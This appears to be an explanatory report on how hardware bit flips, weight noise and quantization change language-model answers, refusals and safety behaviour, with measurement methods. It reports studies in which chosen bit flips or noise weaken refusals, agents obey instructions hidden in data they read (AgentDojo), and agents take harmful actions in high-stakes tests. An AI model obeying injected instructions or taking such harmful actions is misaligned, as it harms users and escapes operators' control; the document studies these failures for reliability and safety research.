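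In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in BF16 and FP16 on the same GPU and examined the point where the two texts separate. With the small model TinyLlama, 59 of 100 maths prompts produced different text in the two formats. Where the texts separated, the median gap between the scores of the two highest-scoring tokens was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases it was exactly zero. For prompts that produced identical text, the median gap at the steps they measured was 5.9. The rounding error built up in earlier layers didn't distinguish the two groups.

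To test this explanation, Du and colleagues recalculated the final token scores in 32-bit precision, but only at steps where the gap was below 0.001. The share of identical texts rose from 41% to 63%, so near-ties at the output caused many of the differences, but not all. Agreement fell back to 44% when they extended the higher precision to more of the model, so reducing the numerical error doesn't always reduce the number of changed answers.

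Between 0.7% and 1.4% of steps had a gap below 0.001. At that rate, a 300-token answer contains two to four such steps, and a tiny disturbance at any of them could change the text. A three-word answer will usually contain none.

When two tokens are almost tied, it is hard to predict which disturbances will change the winner. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) adjusted the input numbers for the prompt "The capital of France is" until two tokens in Llama-3.1-8B were almost tied. They then moved the input across a grid in steps of 10^−10. The winning token differed between about 16% of neighbouring pairs of grid points, and the results formed an irregular pattern of hundreds of separate patches. Away from these artificial ties, most steps of a similar size had no effect on the model's final activations.

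Many of the texts that rounding changed were still correct. Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct write programs for HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, in both formats. Only 26.2% of the programs were identical, but 97.6% had the same test result. About 121 programs changed, and 4 of those switched between passing and failing. Switches were more common in maths. On GSM8K, 19% of the same model's final answers switched between right and wrong.

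### How often a changed answer is wrong

In their follow-up study, Yamamoto and Matsuura measured the same distinction for bit flips in the key-value cache, not the weights. They corrupted cached values for 96 tokens of standing instructions that every request shared. They tested 30 positions, flipping the highest mantissa bit and the sign bit at each, and scored 188,340 answers in four tasks: programming, trivia, multiple-choice reasoning and compliance with a content policy.

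They counted only answers that were correct in the baseline run, and defined two rates:

- The change rate, T, is the share of these answers whose text changes.
- The harm rate, h, is the share that becomes incorrect.

Dividing h by T gives the fraction of changes that are harmful. The results for the highest mantissa bit were:

| Task | Change rate, T | Harm rate, h | Harmful fraction, h/T | 95% interval for h/T |
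|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (Python programming) | 13% | 0.29% | 0.023 | 0 to 0.062 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 64% | 3.8% | 0.060 | 0.046 to 0.076 |
| TriviaQA (held-out questions) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 0.59 | 0.40 to 0.76 |

Yamamoto and Matsuura added 2,160 held-out trivia questions to test predictions they had made from a first, smaller set. With 30 flips, each tested on every question, this gave 64,800 answers. About 343 of those answers changed (0.53%), and 204 became wrong. The harm rate is therefore 204/64,800, or 0.31%, and the harmful fraction is 204/343, or 0.59. When the researchers read the answers themselves, the harmful fraction fell to 0.47, still far above the fractions for the other two tasks.

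The length and form of the answers probably explain much of the difference between tasks. A trivia answer has only a few tokens, so near-ties are rare, but a changed token usually changes the answer itself. A multiple-choice answer in MMLU-Pro can include up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. At least one of them will often change, but the model can still choose the same letter. A program can pass the same tests with different variable names or even a different method.

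The size of the disturbance mattered little. Flipping the highest mantissa bit changes a value by a quarter to a half of its size, while flipping the sign bit changes it by twice its size. Yet sign flips changed 65% of the MMLU-Pro answers and made 4.0% wrong, almost the same as mantissa flips. The harmful fraction for held-out trivia was 0.60 for sign flips and 0.59 for mantissa flips. This makes sense if both kinds of flip are large enough to change the outcome of most near-ties they affect, but too small to overturn a clear lead.

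Changing the batch serves as a baseline, because it disturbs the scores without any bit flip. On the programming problems, it changed nearly as many answers as a flip did but made none wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a mantissa flip did only about two and a half times as much harm as a batch change. That ratio is rough, because the batch change made only about nine answers wrong.

### Which questions go wrong

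Yamamoto and Matsuura also looked for a way to identify vulnerable questions without injecting a fault. They asked the model each question 16 times with random sampling and called the question fragile if at least one of the 16 answers was wrong. Fragile questions accounted for nearly all the harm:

| Task | Share of answers to fragile questions | Changed: fragile / other | Became wrong: fragile / other |
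|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 7.5% | 18% / 12% | 3.9% / 0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 50% | 73% / 55% | 7.3% / 0.37% |
| TriviaQA (held-out) | 11% | 3.0% / 0.22% | 2.8% / 0% |

The average of 0.59 is misleading for the trivia results because the harm from a changed answer depended on how reliable the model's knowledge was. By these rates, about 214 answers changed on fragile questions, where that knowledge was unreliable, and 204 of them became wrong. About 127 answers changed on questions where all 16 samples had been correct, and all of those answers stayed correct.

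On MMLU-Pro, the division was less sharp. About 10% of the changed answers to fragile questions became wrong, compared with 0.7% of the changed answers to other questions. Some of the other questions were probably fragile too. If the model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, there is a 44% chance (0.95^16) that all 16 samples will be correct and the test will not identify the question as fragile.

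A small fault seems to act much like another random draw. The model writes text that it might also have sampled without the fault, and the answer is wrong about as often as it usually is in such samples. Yamamoto and Matsuura's results fit this explanation, although they don't compare the error rates from faults and from sampling question by question. Errors in sampled answers predicted harm better than the size of the smallest gap did, except on trivia. The gap was better at predicting which answers would change at all, except on MMLU-Pro, where nearly every answer changed under at least one flip.

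The same fault could therefore do very different amounts of damage in different services. If all the questions are easy for the model, thousands of changed answers might include no new errors. In a service with many difficult questions, the model would give wrong answers that look like its usual ones, so Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the cached data with a checksum instead of monitoring the answers.

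### What carries over to a corrupted weight

A corrupted weight can change which token wins a near-tie, just as a corrupted cache entry can, because only the change in token scores matters at that point. The harm should also be concentrated on fragile questions, at least for small changes to a weight. Results from rounding make this more plausible. About 3% of the programs that changed between BF16 and FP16 also had a different test result, which is close to the 2.3% of changed programs that a cache flip made wrong. The agreement may be partly luck, because the models and problems were different and the 3% includes improvements.

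The rates for cache flips should not carry over to corrupted weights. Each cache flip changed one number for one token in one layer, and that number could affect other tokens only through attention. A corrupted weight is used to process every token that passes through its layer, including the user's entire prompt.

Two results suggest that this difference in exposure matters. Yamamoto and Matsuura repeated their tests with the user's prompt already in the cache when the flip occurred, so the model read the corrupted value only while processing the last few prompt tokens and generating the answer. On held-out trivia, this roughly halved both the change rate and the harm rate. Huang and colleagues found a similar effect with weight faults. On BoolQ, a fault lowered average accuracy by 1.66 points if it was present while the model processed the prompt, but by 0.59 points if it began at the first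 new token.

However, flipping the highest mantissa bit of an ordinary weight changes the result it contributes to by less than 1%, so the flip could be less disruptive than the same one in a cached value, despite the weight's greater exposure. We can't tell from the cache study which effect is stronger.

The choice of bits also limits the comparison. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's earlier study, flips in the sign bit, the mantissa and the lower exponent bits of a cached BF16 value almost never caused collapse, while flips in the upper exponent bits sometimes did. Their harm rates cover only the milder faults, but a random flip in a weight will sometimes hit the highest exponent bit and ruin every answer.

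Sun and colleagues provide some direct evidence about weights. They grouped their faults by the highest bit that flipped, and flips confined to the mantissa never produced distorted text. If such a flip in a weight does any harm, it should therefore produce a readable wrong answer. Their chart of subtly wrong answers includes some mantissa flips, but it may also count questions that the fault-free model gets wrong.

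A weight fault will also usually last longer than a fault in cached data, because the software discards cached data when it needs the space but keeps the weights. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite one large provider's records, in which 99% of cached blocks had their last reuse within 97 seconds, though blocks of standing instructions remained in use for up to 1,200 minutes. The expected number of wrong answers is h × N, where h is the harm rate and N is the number of requests that read the corrupted data. If a corrupted weight's harm rate were also 0.31%, it would turn about 310 of every 100,000 correct trivia answers into errors.

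### When the fault occurs

Whether an answer recovers from a one-time fault can depend on when the fault occurs. Huang and colleagues injected faults into Phi-3.5-mini at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 of its answers to maths and programming problems. Answers recovered less often from the earlier faults. The start of a solution often sets out the problem and the method, so an error there can affect everything that follows.

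Position alone doesn't explain the results. Huang and colleagues took a single GSM8K problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. At most steps, nearly all the runs still gave the correct answer, but at two, accuracy dropped by up to 10%. They suggest that these two steps produce tokens the calculation depends on, such as numbers, and that a word like "the" matters less. They report the same pattern for other problems but didn't test the explanation.

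A step is critical when a fault can change the token chosen there and the answer depends on that token. The token is easiest to change when the top candidates have nearly equal probabilities. A choice between two equally good phrasings is not critical because the answer doesn't depend on it, and neither is a number that the model gives a very high probability, since a fault is unlikely to change it.

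Accuracy averaged over faults at random decode steps is difficult to interpret. On HumanEval, activation faults at a random step lowered average accuracy by only 0.44 points, compared with 3.95 points for faults at the first token. But the experiment allowed up to 512 tokens and many programs were shorter, so some of the faults came too late to affect the program.

Huang and colleagues also injected faults directly into the key-value cache. On the ARC science questions, accuracy fell by only 0.23 points for DeepSeek 7B and 0.78 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Faults in keys and values had similar effects: Phi-3.5-mini scored 84.16% with faults in keys and 84.28% with faults in values. These scores imply a loss closer to one point, but by either measure the cache was more resilient than the weights.

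These losses are small compared with the 3.8% of MMLU-Pro answers that Yamamoto and Matsuura's flips made wrong, but the figures are not directly comparable. Huang and colleagues report the net change in accuracy, while Yamamoto and Matsuura started only from correct answers. Yamamoto and Matsuura's test also required long written reasoning instead of a one-token answer.

### Written reasoning and beam search

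Longer answers give a fault more chances to change something, but also give the model more chances to recover. Sun and colleagues found the largest average loss on the GSM8K maths problems (3.85%) and almost none on TruthfulQA (0.04%).

Their figures suggest that mistakes carried through from intermediate steps account for only a small part of the loss on maths problems. The 3.85% appears to be an average of six results, from two models and three kinds of fault. If so, the two results for weight faults are 13.09% and 9.36%, and the other four, for faults in activations, must average (6 × 3.85 − 13.09 − 9.36)/4, or about 0.16%. Nearly all the loss came from weight faults, which also produced most of the unreadable text. Faults that happened only once rarely lowered the score, although a plus sign that turns into a minus can spoil a solution.

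Sun and colleagues also tested whether chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering, protects against faults. They compared GSM8K answers that included reasoning with answers to a prompt that asked for only the final number. With reasoning, activation faults left the score almost unchanged. Weight faults reduced it to about 90% of its fault-free value, which was still better than without reasoning. In some cases, the model wrote a wrong token and later corrected itself.

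The design of the activation-fault experiment favours chain of thought. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the researchers injected faults only during the reasoning and not during the final numerical answer. Without written reasoning, every fault hit the answer. The result for weight faults is stronger evidence because those faults lasted through both the reasoning and the answer. But the scores are relative to fault-free accuracy, which is probably lower without written reasoning, so chance could have a larger effect on scores in that condition.

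Beam search can also help a model recover from a fault, because it keeps several candidate texts and chooses the one with the highest overall probability. If a fault puts a bad token into one candidate, the words that follow may become less likely, and another candidate can win. Sun and colleagues tested this with two-bit activation faults in translation and summarization. For the two models specially trained for those tasks, beam search with six candidates gave better protection than greedy decoding, which commits to one token at a time. For the other models, the improvement was not statistically significant. Two candidates gave most of the benefit, and using more mainly added running time.

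The test excluded weight faults because they affect every step. Beam search would probably help less against weight faults, since all the candidates pass through the same corrupted weight and may share the same error.

Worked examples in the prompt may also help. Huang and colleagues injected activation faults at the first token while Phi-3.5-mini answered ARC questions. Its accuracy under faults rose from 78.46% with no examples to 81.76% with ten, while its accuracy without faults stayed fairly stable. The examples may have widened the gap between the right answer and the alternatives, but the researchers didn't measure that gap.

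### Do random faults change particular facts?

A wrong answer to a factual question doesn't show that the fault damaged the model's knowledge of that fact. An experiment could show such damage only if a random bit flip in a weight made the model wrong about one subject, however the question was worded, and left its other answers as good as before. None of the studies described so far reports such a case.

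Liu and Chen come close to testing whether random faults can leave text fluent but answers wrong, since the model stayed near its normal perplexity in most of their random-flip trials. But they didn't test individual facts, and perplexity averages over a whole text, so a model could have started giving the wrong birthplace for a few people without visibly changing the score. Yan and colleagues give an example in which a model names the wrong author for the Harry Potter books, but it involves a deliberately chosen bit and a single question, so it can't show that the rest of the model's knowledge survived.

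The test scores look more like general degradation than a loss of facts. With a weight fault during prefill, Huang and colleagues' three models lost an average of 1.38 points on ARC and 1.90 on OpenBookQA, which both test science knowledge. They lost 1.46 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and 4.20 on HumanEval programming problems. If random faults mainly erased facts, the science scores should have fallen more than the others.

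Yamamoto and Matsuura's results with cache flips support the same conclusion. The 204 wrong trivia answers came from only 33 questions, each of which went wrong under about six of the 30 flips on average. Errors spread at random over the 2,160 questions would have affected about 195 of them. The repeated failures suggest that the flips exposed facts the model already knew poorly, rather than each removing a different fact.

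A selective error is still possible in principle. If a damaged weight multiplies an activation that is close to zero for most subjects and large for one, the damage could go unnoticed until somebody asks about that subject. This is more plausible in FP16 than in BF16. In FP16, a weight of 0.02 that becomes 1,311 adds only 0.13 when the activation is 0.0001, whereas in BF16 the weight can become 6.8 × 10^36, which would overwhelm the result even at that activation.

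Researchers have made models give particular false answers by flipping chosen bits, but this doesn't show how often a random fault would have the same effect. For random faults, "factual error" is best understood as a wrong answer to a factual question, not as evidence that a stored fact has changed.

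## Can a hardware fault make a model produce harmful content?

Chat models usually refuse some requests because of their training, the operator's instructions or both. If a fault turned refusals into answers, the model would write coherent and perhaps accurate text that its developers wanted it to withhold.

Three claims need separate evidence: that somebody can choose bit flips that make a model produce harmful content, that a random flip can do this, and that random flips do it often enough to matter. The evidence for the first is good. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that weakened refusals by flipping as few as 5 to 25 bits.

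Five random bit flips will practically never hit the five specific bits that an attack needs. But other combinations might have the same effect, and nobody knows how many there are, so only experiments with random faults can show how often such faults make a model produce harmful content.

### A rule about medical advice

In the policy test by Yamamoto and Matsuura described earlier, 11 of 30 random flips in the cached instructions led Qwen3-8B to decline a request for medical advice and then make a medical claim anyway. The instructions described the model as a support assistant for a small software company. The researchers wrote 100 borderline medical requests and kept the 89 that the model declined with the rule in place and answered without it.

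All 12 breaches were answers to two requests. One request was about a stiff neck, and the model answered the other by saying that redness can indicate an infection that needs treatment. These breaches came from flipping the highest mantissa bit. Flipping the sign bit instead gave nearly the same result, with 8 of the 30 flips causing a total of 9 breaches, again in answer to two requests.

These breaches are mild because the claims are ordinary health information. The model wasn't trained to withhold them, since it answered the same requests when the rule was absent. The test therefore measures whether the model follows an operator's instruction, not whether it refuses to help with something dangerous. The fault was also in the stored copy of the instructions, not in the weights.

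The model failed on two requests under the mantissa flips. Both were fragile, meaning the model had sometimes failed on them in ordinary random sampling. Fragile requests made up 13% of the test but accounted for all 12 breaches. The researchers didn't check the sampled policy answers by hand, so the classification of requests as fragile is less certain than the count of breaches.

It is also unclear whether the breaches needed a bit flip. Changing the batch altered 17% of the policy answers, the same share as a flip, and none of the changed answers broke the rule. But the batch comparison tested each request only once, while the flips tested each one 30 times. The mantissa flips caused a breach in 12 of the 60 answers to the two vulnerable requests, or 20%. If batch changes caused breaches at the same rate, testing each request once would still show none more than 60% of the time.

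### Random weight faults in agents

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, come closest to testing harmful behaviour under random weight flips. They studied agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. In each faulty run, they flipped two random bits in one random weight and left them flipped until the run ended. They made 6,814 runs on 218 tasks, including more than 2,400 fault-free runs.

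Two of the three benchmarks concern security or harm. In AgentDojo, an outsider hides instructions in data that the agent reads, and the attack succeeds if the agent follows them. Agentic Misalignment tests whether the agent takes a harmful action when it faces decisions with serious consequences.

| Measure | Model | Without a fault | With a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% | 32.5% |
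| | Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| | Granite4.1-30B | 51.3% | 49.7% |
| Agentic Misalignment, harmful actions | Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| | Granite4.1-30B | 5.6% | 4.5% |

On AgentDojo, the faults made almost no difference on average. Rubey and colleagues compared only runs in which the agent still completed the user's task correctly, so collapsed runs can't have hidden an increase.

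The rise of 8.9 points for Qwen3.6-27B on Agentic Misalignment is harder to judge because the researchers give no counts or confidence intervals. The percentages would fit 18 harmful actions in 54 runs without a fault and 38 in 90 runs with one. With those counts, the 95% interval for the difference would be about −7 to +25 points, and it would still include zero with twice as many runs. If the other two models had the same numbers of runs, their declines would amount to one or two runs each. The researchers call for stricter statistics to separate the effect of faults from ordinary variation.

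Collapse may also have lowered the harmful-action rates. On AgentDojo, 11.3% of Qwen3.6-27B's faulty runs included a "token storm", in which the model repeats a single token until it reaches its output limit. A model in that state can't take a harmful action. The researchers report excluding such runs only for AgentDojo.

Individual faults can do harm even when the average effect is near zero. Rubey and colleagues replayed one random fault that had led Qwen3.6-27B to obey an attacker on all the AgentDojo samples. The attack success rate rose from 31% to 43%, while the share of user tasks completed went from 56% to 58%. On the tasks set in the workplace chat program Slack, attack success rose from 57% to 92%.

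This replay is the best evidence here that a random weight fault can weaken a safeguard without damaging the model's other abilities. It doesn't show how common such faults are, because the researchers chose this one after it had caused a failure. Since the average attack success rate stayed flat, faults like it must be rare, or other faults must offset them by making attacks less successful.

Neither benchmark tests whether a model refuses a user's harmful request. Wen and colleagues tested the effects of random weight flips only on mathematics and programming. None of the experiments described here properly measures refusal under random weight flips, so experiments with random noise and coarse rounding have to serve as substitutes.

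### Noise spread over all the weights

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random noise to every weight of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. If θ stands for the original weights and d for a random direction scaled to the size of each layer's weights, the altered model is

θ + α·d

With α = 0.25, the noise changes each layer's weights by a quarter of their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). The researchers sent each altered model 80 harmful requests and searched the answers for refusal phrases. In a separate test of 520 requests, the models without noise had failed to refuse between 0.19% and 2.5%.

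Refusals held up under small amounts of noise but failed abruptly as the noise increased, while scores on multiple-choice tests changed more gradually. Peng and colleagues call the region where refusals hold up a "safety basin". They found a similar basin when they judged responses with a classifier instead of by refusal phrases.

Examples from Llama-2-7B show that a model can stop refusing harmful requests before it loses the ability to write coherently. At α = −0.25, the model correctly added up a company's spending but began to comply with a request about computer viruses that it normally refuses. At α = +0.25, it still refused that request but failed to add up the spending. At −0.5 and +0.5, it answered both prompts with nonsense. The model's perplexity on ordinary prompts stayed low until α went beyond about ±0.4.

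A single bit flip will usually change a weight matrix by either far less or far more than the noise that defeated the refusals. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, each with a typical size of about 0.02, has a norm of about 82, so noise at α = 0.25 makes a total change of about 20, spread over nearly 17 million weights. In FP16, flipping the highest exponent bit of one such weight changes it by about 1,311, or 16 times the norm. Any other flip changes the weight by at most 0.4% of the norm, and flipping the highest mantissa bit changes it by only 0.0078, or 0.01% of the norm.

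Many flips in an INT8 model would be more like this noise, because each flip changes a weight by a limited amount. With the INT8 scale used earlier, about 0.18% of all bits would have to flip to produce an average error of a quarter of a typical weight. That is roughly 100 million flips in a model with 7 billion weights, far more than an operator would expect from stray faults.

How much noise refusals can withstand also depends on training. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) applied the same noise test to versions of Qwen2.5-7B and found that the fine-tuning method affected how quickly refusals failed. Noise can even make a model safer. Peng and colleagues found that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) tailored to the original model worked much less often after slight changes to its weights.

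### Noise in the activations

In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added random noise to the activations in every layer, with new noise at each pass, and left the weights unchanged. They sent the models harmful requests and used another model, Llama Guard 2, to label each answer safe or unsafe. They repeated each test 12 times. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

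| Model | Unsafe answers without noise | Highest average with noise | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1% | 31.3% | 0.0095 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2% | 32% | 0.0075 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2% | 15.8% | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 5% | 31.4% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 7B | 6% | 26.1% | 0.08 |
| Qwen2 7B | 12% | 26.3% | 0.00325 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 30% | 35.2% | 0.009 |

The increase for most models is too large to be due to chance. But the researchers had searched for noise levels that changed the score significantly while the text stayed coherent. The results show that such levels exist for these models, but they don't measure how often a disturbance of arbitrary size would have the same effect. Also, a hardware fault typically begins with one wrong number, whereas this noise altered every activation in every layer.

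Shahani and Scheutz found no such level for Qwen2.5 7B, which went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent text or no output. They suggest that reinforcement learning during safety training made the model's refusals more robust, but they didn't test this explanation.

They also warn that Llama Guard 2 may label incoherent text as harmful. They limited the noise and checked responses by hand to reduce this problem. If some mislabelled answers remained, the true increases would be smaller than those in the table.

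### Rounding the weights

Quantization to 4 bits is another substitute for random faults. It rounds the weights, which changes nearly all of them slightly and in a way unrelated to safety. Unlike a hardware fault, rounding is deliberate and limits the size of each error.

The effect of quantization on refusals varies by model. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B refused 37.3% of harmful medical requests at 16 bits and 30.7% at 4 bits. It kept its multiple-choice accuracy better than the other models did, so stable accuracy did not guarantee stable refusals. This decline was much smaller than the differences between models, whose refusal rates at 16 bits ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%.

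Rounding can also make a model refuse more. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on 250 harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. The average refusal rate barely moved, from 18.6% at 16 bits to 19.1% at 4 bits, but the average hid large changes in individual models. The rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

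More refusals don't necessarily make a model safer. According to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks when quantized to 4 bits. But its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it may just have become more likely to refuse anything in that style.

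Individual answers change more than refusal rates do. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports results for 320 harmful requests with the key-value cache stored in fewer bits. At 4 bits, DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate fell only from 51.9% to 49.7%, but the model complied with 13.3% of the requests it had originally refused. These figures imply that it stopped refusing about 22 requests and started refusing about 15 others.

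At 2 bits, the losses were severe for most models. Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate fell from 72.8% to 71.6% at 3 bits and to 13.4% at 2 bits. The refusal rate alone doesn't show how many of the new answers were useful to someone with bad intentions, because nonsense also counts as not refusing.

### Which fails first, the refusal or the ability?

A model's refusals may be fragile. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) summarizes research that traces refusal to small parts of a model, such as sparse regions of the weights or one or several directions (patterns across thousands of numbers) in the activations. In one of the studies it describes, removing a single direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

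*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of the answer. When the researchers started answers with a stock refusal, even models without safety training gave fewer harmful answers. A fault that changed the first tokens could therefore greatly affect the rest of the answer. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's policy test, however, the model still opened with a refusal and violated the policy later.

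However, a random change is unlikely to remove one particular direction. Peng and colleagues give the typical overlap (cosine similarity) between two random directions as √(2/(πn)) for n weights. With 7 billion weights, this is about 0.00001, so almost none of a random change is in the direction an attacker would choose. Direction also affects how much a model can change and stay safe. *AsFT* (2025) found that models stayed safe under much larger changes along the direction in which safety training had moved the weights than along a harmful direction.

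A fault that is large enough to disturb refusal anyway may also destroy the knowledge and reasoning needed for useful harmful help. The chance of such help is

P(refusal fails) × P(the ability survives, given that refusal fails)

Most of the experiments above measure only the first factor. Qwen2.5 7B went directly from refusal to incoherence, which suggests that the second factor can be close to zero. In Qwen2 7B, unsafe answers peaked at 26.3% and then fell to 18.8% when the noise increased slightly, perhaps because the model was becoming less able to comply. The 5% accuracy in Yan and colleagues' "bad" group, which came from chosen bits, may also mean that the ability to comply was reduced.

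In Shahani and Scheutz's tests, the ability to solve hard problems declined before refusals did as noise was added. A reasoning model based on Llama-3.1 8B solved 4 of 15 competition maths problems without noise and an average of 1.8 at σ = 0.007, which doesn't fully support their conclusion that reasoning remains largely intact under noise. At the same noise level, the ordinary Llama-3.1 8B chat model gave unsafe answers to only 1.8% of harmful requests, compared with 1% without noise. The comparison is limited because the models had different training and the maths test was small.

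Still, the replayed fault in the agent study and Llama-2's answers at α = −0.25 show that a safeguard can fail while other abilities survive. The policy test suggests that a model with a small fault mishandles borderline requests but seldom complies with requests it would otherwise firmly refuse.

### Why one shocking sentence proves little

A model that writes a threat after a hardware fault might have written something similar without the fault. Qwen3.6-27B took a harmful action in a third of its runs without a fault, so one harmful action after a bit flip is unsurprising. Even at Llama-3.1 8B's rate of 1% without noise, 1,000 harmful requests would produce about 10 unsafe answers, and a researcher looking for an alarming one could probably find it.

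The wording of a single sentence is also weak evidence of what the fault changed. Models learn hostile phrases from their training text, and a disturbance in the token scores can produce one without changing how the model responds to other requests. If harmful output were a distinct mode of failure, the same fault should cause it on many unrelated prompts where the fault-free model behaved well, and should leave most of the model's other abilities intact. A single quotation could equally come from general damage, a small change in the scores of two nearly tied tokens, or a prompt that asked for the offending text.

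## Which measurements tell the failures apart?

No single score shows whether a fault has damaged the model generally, caused a few wrong answers or made it refuse fewer harmful requests. Every common measure is affected by several kinds of failure and fails to detect others, so an evaluator needs to apply more than one, in a sensible order.

### What average accuracy hides

Task accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Its average over many trials doesn't show how the losses are spread across them. In a hypothetical example, a model without faults answers 80% of questions correctly. One type of fault makes it collapse and get every question wrong in 5% of trials but has no effect in the others, so mean accuracy is 0.95 × 80%, or 76%. Another type never causes collapse but lowers accuracy by four percentage points in every trial, so the mean is also 76%.

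You can tell the two faults apart by looking at the scores of individual trials. With the first fault, 95 of every 100 trials score 80% and five score zero, while with the second, every trial scores about 76%. This works only if each trial includes many questions. Sun and colleagues undid each flip after a single question, so each trial's answer could only be right or wrong, and only the text the model generated could show whether it had broken down.

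Sun and colleagues warn that accuracy can make a model look resilient while the quality of its text falls. In their multiple-choice tests, the software took the option the model scored highest as its answer, so the model didn't write anything. A model that repeats one symbol in conversation might still score the correct option highest.

### Two kinds of perplexity

Perplexity can describe either the damaged model or the text it writes. If p_1 to p_N are the probabilities that a model gives to the N tokens of a text, each based on the tokens before it, the perplexity is

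exp(−(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N)/N)

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/6 has a perplexity of 6.

Many fault studies run the damaged model on a reference text, such as a set of Wikipedia articles, and measure its perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting each token. Collapse raises perplexity enormously, but a wrong fact barely changes it. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 6 on a 1,000-token text, and a fault lowers the probability of one name in it from 90% to 0.1%. The model would almost certainly get that name wrong, but its perplexity would rise only to 6.04. Perplexity on encyclopedia articles is also a poor measure of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because the articles contain no such requests. In Peng and colleagues' noise tests, Llama-2-7B began to comply with a harmful request while its perplexity was still low.

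A script that counts only perplexities above 100 as failures can miss the worst ones. If a damaged model returns NaN, its perplexity is also NaN. Under the standard rules for floating-point numbers, NaN is not greater than 100, so the script would count a completely broken model as healthy. It would also miss the inoperative models with a corrupted file header or metadata in a table by Yan and colleagues, which have a perplexity of exactly 100, presumably a placeholder or an upper limit.

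Perplexity and accuracy can also rank the same faults differently. Among the working parts of the model in that table, flips in the feedforward layers gave the worst accuracy but the best perplexity (34.1). Flips in the embeddings gave the best accuracy but a perplexity of 58.3.

The other kind of perplexity is measured by running the damaged model's output through an undamaged model. Random symbols and jumbled words usually score high, but repetitive garbage can score very low because repeated tokens become easy to predict. In *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of models with some weights deliberately removed, researchers gave a model a text that repeated a sentence about a cemetery, and the probabilities of the repeated tokens quickly levelled off near 100%. If a 200-token answer repeats a ten-token sentence, and each token has a probability of 10% the first time and 99% after that, the perplexity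 is only about 1.13.

Other studies have also found low perplexity in repetitive generated text. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used OLMo2-13B to score several short texts. A repetitive text and a very simple one had the lowest perplexities, and a well-formed text that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) found surprisingly low values for looping text and recommends adding other measures.

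Yamamoto and Matsuura suggest that operators could detect collapsed output with a perplexity threshold or a repetition ratio. A perplexity threshold will catch loops only if it flags unusually low scores as well as high ones.

### Similarity to the baseline run

The ROUGE-L score of a new answer against the baseline answer is usually 2L/(m + n), where m and n are the word counts of the two answers and L is the length of the longest sequence of words they share in the same order.

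The score doesn't depend on which words changed. In an invented example, the baseline answer to a sum is "The answer is 12". The wrong answer "The answer is 21" shares three of its four words and scores 0.75, while the correct answer "She has a dozen eggs left" shares none and scores 0. In a real example from Yamamoto and Matsuura, "Oxygen" replaced "Helium" in a longer answer, and the score was 0.951. It would have been about as high if the changed word had reversed the meaning.

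BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts how many short word sequences in one text also occur in the other. Yamamoto and Matsuura did not use it because it penalizes harmless changes in word order too heavily. They added BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, so it gives more credit for paraphrases. But BERTScore can look high even when most outputs have collapsed. When they flipped the highest exponent bit in the key-value cache, 127 of 150 trials collapsed and mean ROUGE-L was 0.129, but mean BERTScore was still 0.749.

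Another measure is the share of token positions at which an answer differs from the baseline. It can exaggerate a change, because one extra word near the start shifts everything after it. Flipping the highest mantissa bit changed 42.7% of answers, and answers differed from the baseline at 24.8% of positions on average. That average includes the unchanged answers, so the changed ones must have differed at about 58% of positions. A similar calculation gives the changed answers an average ROUGE-L of about 0.68, which is still a substantial overlap.

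Text comparison can't detect a fault that shifts the model's probabilities without changing the chosen tokens. The expected Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence can. Let P(y|x) be the healthy model's probability of the output y for a prompt x, and P′(y|x) the probability after a bit flip. The expected KL divergence is

E_x [ Σ_y P′(y|x) × ln( P′(y|x) / P(y|x) ) ]

where the sum covers all possible outputs and E_x is the average over prompts. Yan and colleagues use this formula, under the name "sensitivity entropy", to measure how strongly a bit affects the model. If y is the next token, the sum covers the vocabulary. The result is zero if no probability changes, and it becomes large if the damaged model favours outputs that the healthy model considered nearly impossible.

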